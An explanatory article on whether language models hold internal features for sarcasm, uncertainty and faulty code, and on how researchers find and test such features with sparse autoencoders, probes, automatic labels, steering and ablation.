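# Do language models contain internal features for sarcasm, uncertainty and buggy code, and how are such features tested?

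## What is a feature, and what would it mean for one to detect sarcasm, uncertainty or a bug?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. To do this, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers for every word, and interpretability researchers study which properties of the text those numbers reflect. They usually describe the numbers in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers that a researcher proposes as representing one property, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. The researcher can be wrong, so a proposed sarcasm feature may not represent sarcasm.

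In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for sarcasm and code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. Other researchers have looked for directions that mark questions a model cannot answer. To judge such reports, readers need to know how researchers find a direction and what it could mean for a direction to detect something.

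### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of component in each layer: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time. Every component reads the current vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

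An activation is the list of numbers at a given token and layer. The residual stream is the running vector that all the components read from and add to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the model, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the stream to a shared communication channel. Because components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what an early layer writes stays available to much later ones unless something cancels it. Attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the word "great" cannot depend on the words after it. If a remark turns out to be sarcastic only in the next sentence, no feature can detect the sarcasm at "great".

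### Properties as directions

Researchers call the idea that models store properties as directions the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of an observation about the word vectors of earlier networks: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". The step from man to woman is roughly the same wherever it starts, which is what having a direction for gender amounts to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general claim as a sum. An activation x is approximately

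x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one property and each a is the strength with which that property is present. To read off a property, one takes the dot product of the activation with its direction: multiply the matching entries and add up the products.

Researchers have not settled how widely this holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples are evidence against the strong version; for instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but finding a direction for one property doesn't justify assuming that another property has one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined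 only for a specified model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

How researchers define a feature can by itself determine whether they find it. In one example, researchers trained a small model on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers for reading "black" or "white" from its activations scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while classifiers for "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. A search for sarcasm could fail in the same way if the model represented, say, mockery and insincerity separately.

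### More properties than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If every property needed its own perpendicular direction, a model could represent only as many properties as its activations have entries. A few thousand is not many for a model that handles cities, programming languages and tones of voice. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks get around this limit through superposition, which means representing more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference causes few problems as long as each property is absent from most texts, because then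 few properties are present at once.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose an activation has only two entries and the model must record three properties, which might as well be sarcasm, doubt and a bug. It can place them at 120 degrees to each other:

- sarcasm: v₁ = (1, 0)
- doubt: v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- bug: v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

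A passage that is only sarcastic has the activation (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. A passage that is both sarcastic and doubtful has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the correct properties at half strength. If all three properties are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method can tell that activation from the activation of a passage with none of them.

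### The sparse autoencoder

In the toy example the directions are known. In a trained model they are not, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to estimate them from activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned set. Each unit i of the SAE first computes a strength,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the unit's row in the encoder matrix (often written W_enc) and bᵢ is an offset that sets how strong the match must be before the unit becomes active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths, with one direction dᵢ for each unit and a constant vector c:

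x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises total activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error.

The penalty pulls the learned directions towards the model's own. Take the doubtful passage from the toy example, with activation (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE whose directions lay along the two axes could rebuild it perfectly from 0.5 of (−1, 0) and 0.87 of (0, 1), a total activity of 1.37. An SAE that had learned v₂ itself would need a total of 1. The reconstructions are equally good, so v₂ has the lower loss only because of the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the measured strengths. If the true strength is 1 and only one unit is active, at strength a, the loss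 is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives 0.9 instead of 1. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes later designs that avoid this shrinkage, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each token.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the units in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The units don't come with labels, so a person or another model has to look at what makes each one active and write a label for it.

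### Probes and differences of means

Someone looking specifically for sarcasm can skip the SAE and start from labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs help to discover concepts nobody thought to look for, while simpler methods have tended to do better on concepts known beforehand.

One of these methods is the linear probe, a classifier that takes an activation x and computes the probability of the property as σ(w · x + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the w and b that best predict the labels, and w is then the candidate direction. The other method, which needs no training, averages the activations of texts with the property and those of texts without it, then subtracts the second average from the first to get μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out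 that if the texts come in pairs that differ only in the property, the subtraction cancels whatever each pair has in common.

The difference of means and a probe can give quite different directions, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why. In a two-dimensional example, sarcasm adds (1, 0) to the activation, and informality, which varies independently of sarcasm, adds z times (1, 1). The difference of means is (1, 0), the true direction of sarcasm, but a reading along it also includes z from informality. A probe detects sarcasm better by using (1, −1), where informality cancels completely, even though this direction is 45 degrees from the one sarcasm adds. If the sarcastic examples are also more informal by 0.5 on average, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which mixes the two properties.

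Real models show gaps of this kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared probe and difference-of-means directions for whether the model would follow its system instructions or its user when the two conflict. Both separated the cases cleanly, yet they were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.069 (1 would mean the same line). Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along each kind of direction to see whether LLaMA-2-13B would then treat them as true. When the directions were learned from statements about cities, the probe's moved the model 13 per cent of the way towards treating the false statements as true and the difference of means moved it 77 per cent, although their accuracy as classifiers was very similar. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the figures were 55 and 58 per cent.

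A low probe score does not prove that a property is absent. Shi and colleagues show that if a model stores two rare properties in a single number, one as positive values and the other as negative values, no linear probe explains more than half the variance of either, even though a pair of ReLUs recovers both almost perfectly.

### Why these three properties are hard

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is comparatively easy to check, because texts about the bridge mostly name it. Sarcasm can't be identified from a list of words, since "Thanks so much for your help" is sincere or cutting depending on what the help was like. The closest careful study of such a property is about rhetorical questions. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on questions from Twitter and from Reddit. Probes trained on one source still separated rhetorical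 from genuine questions fairly well on the other. But when two probes from different sources ranked the same texts, the overlap between their top-ranked examples was often below 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same set. Some probes responded to an argumentative stance that ran through a whole passage, others to the syntax of a single question. Probes for sarcasm could well detect different properties in the same way.

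Uncertainty poses a different difficulty because, as Liang and colleagues note, there is no ground truth for how uncertain a model is. Researchers therefore test a measure of uncertainty against something they can verify, usually whether the model's answer was correct. Outward signs of uncertainty can also mislead. When Liang and colleagues repeatedly sampled a small Qwen model on one mathematical question, it gave the same wrong answer each time, which looks like confidence, but its activation lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

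Whether code has a bug often has a definite answer, but the answer depends on what the program is meant to do. A loop that stops just before the last item in a list can be a bug in one program and correct in another, and the code may look normal in either case.

Sarcasm, uncertainty and bugs can also come from someone other than the model. When a character in a novel says "I think the capital of France might be Lyon", the text expresses doubt, but the novelist has none, and a model reading it may have none either. A model can process somebody else's sarcasm without being sarcastic, and it can recognise a bug in a user's program or be about to write one of its own. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They also found that many features are active both on instances of a concept and on abstract discussion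 of it, as with insecure code and essays about insecure code. It is therefore easy to label a feature as detecting one of these properties when it responds to something closely related.

| Property | Easily confused neighbour | Neighbour without the property | Property without the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ironic remark | The word "irony", or talk about irony | A dictionary entry for "irony" | "Lovely weather", said in a downpour |
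| The model's own doubt | Doubt that a text expresses | A character who is unsure of the capital of France | A plainly worded question about an obscure person |
| Faulty code | An error message | A correct program that rejects bad input with an error | A loop that stops one step early, with no message |

### Three senses of "detect"

In the weakest sense, a feature detects sarcasm if it correlates with sarcasm, meaning that it is active more often or more strongly on sarcastic texts than on others. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a notion of representation that requires only correlation. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

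The usual metrics measure correlation. Precision is how often the property is present when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the property is present. Papers on features often call these specificity and sensitivity, although "specificity" has another meaning in medical statistics. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Precision and F1 depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of test cases that have the property. A feature that is active on 80 per cent of sarcastic texts and 10 per cent of the rest has a precision of 89 per cent and an F1 of 0.84 if half the texts are sarcastic. If only 2 per cent are sarcastic, precision falls to 14 per cent and F1 to 0.24, while AUROC stays the same. *AxBench* (2025) notes that real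 text is closer to the 2 per cent case.

Correlation alone doesn't show what a feature represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges. Its activity correlates simultaneously with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and an element of texture. A feature that is active on sarcastic tweets may also correlate with complaint, exclamation marks and the phrase "oh great". In a stronger sense of "detect", a feature must track the property even when someone changes the surface cues. A sarcasm feature should be active on sarcasm that lacks the stock phrase, and inactive when the phrase is used sincerely. Templeton and colleagues ran a small test of this sort on their code-error feature. It was active on the misspelling "rihgt" as a variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so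 it does not simply mark typos. However, it was also active where programs exited with a nonzero error code, which a correct program can do on purpose.

Whether a feature has made a mistake depends on what it tracks. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) lists three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. For example, a feature that is active on a sincere "oh, brilliant" has made an error if it represents sarcasm, but not if it represents the phrase.

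The remaining sense is use, meaning that the feature affects what the model does next. Good classification does not establish this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews work in which probes could read a linguistic property from a model's activations even though the model was trained on data where that property was no help with the task. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, such as steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations, or ablation, which removes its contribution. Use does not imply tracking, either. A model might rely heavily on a feature for error messages when it judges whether code is faulty. Intervening on that feature would then change the model's judgments, even though the feature did not track the faults themselves.

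## What do top-activating examples and automatic labels establish?

Most published labels for SAE features come from collecting passages on which a feature is active and describing what they have in common. Such a label is evidence of correlation, the weakest sense of "detect". The strength of the evidence depends on which passages were used to write the label and which were used to test it.

### From passages to a label

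Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the procedure for SAEs on the open-weight models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through the models and recorded how strongly each SAE feature was active on each token. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and asked a second language model to describe the pattern. One feature was active on passages with "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and the second model's label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Labelling a million features this way cost about $200.

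The passages are short, and Paulo and colleagues expect the method to do badly on features that depend on a longer stretch of text. This is a problem for sarcasm, because the sentence that makes a remark sarcastic may be a paragraph away. The method also has trouble with rare features. In an SAE with 131,000 units per layer, about 15 per cent were never active in the 10 million tokens, so there were no examples to label them from.

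A label also depends on which active passages the labelling model reads. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest passages were concise and described those passages well, but often did not fit weaker ones. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activation covered more of the feature's activity, but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

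Two models can give the same feature labels that mean different things, even when they follow the same procedure. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, feature 9183 from GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "words related to irony", and GPT-4o mini labelled it as instances of the word "irony" and its variations. Both labels cover "ironic" and "ironically", but only the first covers "sarcastic" or "mockery". Neither implies that the feature is active on an ironic remark. The site also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. "Irony" and "ironic" are at the top, followed by "paradox" and "twist", with "sarc" a little lower. Because this list shows what the feature promotes, not what activates it, choosing between the labels would require testing the feature on a passage that contains "sarcastic"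 and no form of "irony". The feature is more likely to respond to particular words than to a speaker's attitude, because the SAE reads the residual stream when only one of the model's twelve layers has run.

### Scoring a label

Researchers usually check a label by testing whether a model can use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. OpenAI researchers introduced the original version, called simulation, in 2023 for single neurons. A model reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small sample with a large share of top-activating passages, and so a label written from strong examples is tested mainly on more strong examples.

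Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler yes-or-no tasks. In detection, a model reads the label and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. Suppose a feature is active on "great" only in sarcastic remarks, and its label is "the word 'great'". The label would do well on fuzzing, because it matches the right token, but worse on detection, because it also fits sincere uses of the word. With Llama 3.1 70B, either test cost less than $700 per 100,000 features, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. People's ratings of 81 of the labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

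An inaccurate label can still score well, because the passages where the feature is inactive are normally random text, which rarely resembles the passages where it is active. For example, the label "sarcasm" may score well for a feature that responds to complaints, because most random passages contain neither. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, made the test harder by choosing inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. They found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features that respond to several unrelated things. Their own labels have separate components, which a search procedure revises step by step.

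Other researchers have changed how labels are written. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote labels in a small formal language instead of free English. These labels were as accurate as ordinary ones and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that proposes competing labels and then writes prompts to test them, which is the kind of test needed for the irony feature. The agent's labels were better than those written in one attempt. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested supposed reasoning features in a similar way, combining counterexamples with tokens injected into other text.

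Even an accurately labelled unit may not correspond to anything the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some parts were random. In one version, the decoder directions were random vectors that stayed fixed during training. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good score therefore supports the label as a description of when the unit is active, but it is weak evidence that training found one of the model's own directions. Small differences in other SAE scores also need caution, because Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that metrics in a standard test suite gave noisy results when rerun on the same SAE.

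### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues set out to measure specificity, meaning how reliably the labelled concept is present when a feature is active. They had chosen the model's middle layer because they expected abstract features there. In earlier work on a tiny model, the same group had checked features for things like Arabic script, where a program can decide whether a token belongs. No program can do this for an abstract concept. They therefore gave the job to Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one under study, which rated about 1,000 instances of activity per feature on this scale:

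| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives detailed results for four features with simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Where these features were strongly active, Claude 3 Opus judged the text highly consistent with the label. Weaker activity matched the labels less closely. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on text about other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

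The decline could have several causes, and we can't tell them apart from the ratings. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring concepts, or interference between directions may have caused the weak activity. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that strong examples don't reveal. For a sarcasm feature, weak activity could therefore be a sensible response to a remark that might be sarcastic, or it could be noise.

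The four features were not a random sample. Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features from the 1-million-unit SAE with 100 random neurons from the model, using Claude 3 Opus to write labels and predict activity on new text. The SAE features scored significantly better on average, and a random selection of them also did better on the specificity scale. This supports SAEs as an improvement on interpreting individual neurons, but it is little evidence about whether any particular label is right.

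A 2024 commentary, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. Its author estimates by eye from the published graph that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10 per cent of the times that feature is active. Claude 3 Opus rated a typical activation "irrelevant". The author compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes something water does only in extreme cases.

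Templeton and colleagues had partly answered this in their paper. They argue that the largest values affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. Setting values below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. One reader replied to the commentary that removing weak activity harms the model's predictions less than removing strong activity, but still harms them, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength.

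Weighting by strength can greatly change how well a label appears to fit. In an invented example, a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. Its strength is 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 tokens about something else. The label fits 10 per cent of the tokens but 69 per cent of the total strength (1,000 out of 1,450). The relevant figure depends on how the feature is used. In steering, researchers often set a feature to several times its observed maximum, so its weak activity hardly matters. According to the commentary, weak activity would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to shut down an AI system whenever its code-error feature became active. False alarms would be too frequent, and a higher threshold would let some real errors through.

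### Sensitivity

A feature that is specific to a concept may still miss many cases of it. Templeton and colleagues could not measure this rigorously, because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a given concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, and then text written to fit the label will not reliably activate it. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every language, but there is no comparable set of sentences for sarcasm.

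Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without using the label. They gave a language model 15 short passages on which a feature was active and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it is active. They tested 2,061 features from a million-unit SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with excellent scores for their automatic labels, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

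Poor imitation explains few of the generated passages' failures to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues showed people 62 passages that had failed, mixed with genuine examples and passages for unrelated features. The people rated 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the genuine ones.

Most well-labelled features did well on this test, but average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 in those with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can be active in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature can be inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. A "sarcasm" feature in a very large SAE is therefore likely to miss some kinds of sarcasm.

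The results probably overstate the sensitivity of features for properties like sarcasm. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active fairly often and stayed active when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. In the million-unit SAEs, these criteria excluded 79 per cent of features. The test also uses passages similar to those that already activate the feature, so a feature that is active only on sarcastic uses of "oh great" could score 100 per cent while missing all deadpan sarcasm. To detect such gaps, researchers need sarcastic texts collected without reference to the feature.

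### Why rarity matters

Suppose such a collection exists, and a feature does well on it. The following figures are invented. One remark in 1,000 is sarcastic, and the feature is active on 90 per cent of sarcastic remarks and 1 per cent of all others. Among 100,000 remarks, 100 are sarcastic and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 999 of the 99,900 remarks that are not sarcastic. The share of its activity that is correct is

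90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. With equal numbers of sarcastic and other remarks, it would be right about 99 per cent of the time. Detection and fuzzing scores usually come from balanced samples of this kind, although there the balance is between passages with and without the feature's activity.

A higher threshold may help. If it reduced sensitivity to 50 per cent and false alarms to 0.01 per cent, the feature would be active on 50 sarcastic remarks and about 10 others. About 83 per cent of its activations would then be correct, but it would miss half the sarcastic remarks. A feature can therefore have convincing top-activating examples and still be a poor detector at any single threshold.

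These measures are easy to confuse across papers. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the feature when they report that labels based on top examples have high specificity and low sensitivity. Their sensitivity is the share of the feature's active passages that the label fits, which is close to what Templeton and colleagues call specificity.

### Reading a feature from the weights

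Some features are hard to describe by the text that activates them because they mainly affect the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. Its label, written from passages that activate the feature, scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that labels based on the passages that activate a feature can never show what changes when the feature is switched on or off. They work from the weights instead, without any text. They normalise a feature's decoder direction, then multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. The result shows which tokens the feature promotes. Neuronpedia's list of tokens for the irony feature comes from a similar calculation. A feature passes their test if its ten most promoted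 tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

On average across layers, 24 per cent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B passed. These shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features at one chosen layer would meet each criterion. They then checked the predictions in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting a passing feature to zero on the passage that activated it most strongly and measuring the change in the score of the token it promotes most. They compared each passing feature with a similar one that had failed the test, and the passing feature produced the larger change in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer.

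A feature that fails this test can still be meaningful. Liu and Deng found that many features strongly affect where the next layer's attention heads attend, whether or not they promote a coherent set of tokens. A feature that changed how the model interprets a sarcastic remark might fail because it promotes different words in different conversations, while a feature for the vocabulary of irony would be more likely to pass. The method provides causal evidence, which top-activating passages cannot, but it works better for features that represent words than for those that represent attitudes.

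In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also start from the decoder direction. They insert it into a language model's activations and train the later layers to write a label for it. The trained model can label features it was not trained on, without top-activating passages.

### Turning activations directly into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in English without using SAE features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)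 contrasts this with an SAE, where researchers add labels after training. In an NLA, the English description takes the place of the code.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains why the second copy is needed. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description against it directly. Reconstructing the activation from the description is an indirect check. Using the descriptions, the reconstructor recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in Claude models' activations.

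The descriptions could allow good reconstruction without being true, because the two copies might have developed a private code in which words do not have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is evidence against a private code. They also tested inputs where they knew some of the information the activation should encode, and the descriptions recovered more of that information as training went on. SAE features active on the same tokens generally agreed with the descriptions.

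The researchers tested causal relevance on a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

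The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that do not appear in the input. General themes are more often right than specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

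In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in NLA descriptions for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even while reconstruction kept improving. Reconstruction is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a description contains what a researcher wants to know.

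Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, could infer more than the activation encodes. This also makes its descriptions of sarcasm or doubt harder to trust. If an activation encoded only an exaggerated compliment and a bad situation, the verbaliser might write that the speaker was being sarcastic, even though the model under study had not yet connected the two.

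## What do steering and ablation establish?

Steering and ablation test whether a feature affects what the model does, which top-activating passages cannot show. Researchers change the activations partway through the model, then run the remaining layers on them. If the output changes, the feature's label may be right, but there can be other explanations.

### The interventions

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation x:

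x′ = x + αd

In the earlier toy model, the sarcasm direction is (1, 0) and the doubt direction is (−0.5, 0.87), which is also the activation of a doubtful passage. Adding the sarcasm direction to that activation with α = 1 gives (0.5, 0.87), where sarcasm and doubt both read 0.5. With α = 2, the result is (1.5, 0.87), where sarcasm reads 1.5 and doubt reads 0, so the intervention has erased the doubt while adding sarcasm. Directions in real models usually overlap far less, but a large α magnifies the effect of even a small overlap.

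Clamping sets an SAE feature to a chosen strength c. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction and left the remainder alone. Only one term of the sum changes, so the result is

x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

where f(x) is the feature's original strength. Suppose the highest strength ever observed is 4 and a researcher clamps the feature at five times that, so c = 20. The intervention adds 20d on a token where the feature was inactive and 16d on a token where its strength was already 4. Templeton and colleagues did this at every token. With the transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet advised someone going to a shop down the street to walk across the bridge. Without steering, it just advised walking.

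Ablating an SAE feature means clamping it at zero, which subtracts its contribution:

x′ = x − f(x)d

A passage that is both sarcastic and doubtful has the toy activation (0.5, 0.87). If the SAE assigns each property a strength of 1, removing sarcasm leaves (−0.5, 0.87), exactly the activation of a doubtful passage. A direction from a probe or a difference of means has no f(x), so researchers usually remove everything that lies along it:

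x′ = x − (d · x)d

where d has length 1. In the example d · x is 0.5, and the result is (0, 0.87). Sarcasm now reads zero, but doubt reads 0.75 instead of 1, because part of the doubt direction lay along the sarcasm direction and went with it.

Weight orthogonalisation makes this kind of removal permanent. A layer's components write to the residual stream through matrices, and the columns of such a matrix W are the vectors from which it builds its output. The edit removes each column's component along d:

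W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

If d = (1, 0), the edit changes a matrix with columns (2, 3) and (1, 4) into one with columns (0, 3) and (0, 4). Applying this edit to every matrix and constant that writes to the residual stream, including the matrix that supplies the initial token vectors, prevents the model from writing along d. The edited model needs no further intervention while it runs, but it also loses d on texts where that direction served another purpose.

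### Active features and used features

Ablating features one at a time is slow, because each active feature at each token needs its own run of the model. Attribution is a cheaper estimate. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and calls the difference between their scores m. The gradient g records how quickly m changes as each entry of the activation changes, and a feature's attribution is

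f(x)(g · d)

If the feature's strength is 2 and g · d is 0.3, the attribution is 0.6, so removing the feature should lower m by about 0.6. The same gradient can be used for every feature. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the feature's strength falls to zero, which it may not. If m were the square of the feature's strength, then at strength 2 the slope would be 4 and the attribution 8, but removing the feature would lower m by only 4.

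Templeton and colleagues tried both methods on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They compared the scores of "Sacramento", the right answer, and "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all concepts useful for working out the answer. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength and the California feature 97th, so a search for the most active features could easily have missed both. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the largest attributions. Across this prompt and one about a character's feelings, ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation strength.

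A feature can therefore be active without the model using it. One for faulty code might be strongly active on a buggy line while the model's next token depends entirely on other features. A feature that has little effect on one prompt may also matter on another. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

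Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, the same methods sometimes picked out broad features for trivia questions or place names. On some prompts they found mainly features for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. These two cases show a clear gap between a feature being active and the model using it, but two prompts can't show how large that gap usually is.

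### Explaining a steering effect

Steering often puts a model in states it never reaches by itself. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features tend to be active together in ordinary text, whereas clamping changes only one. At about 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was clamped to ten times its observed maximum. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the output in a way that fits its label, but much weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths.

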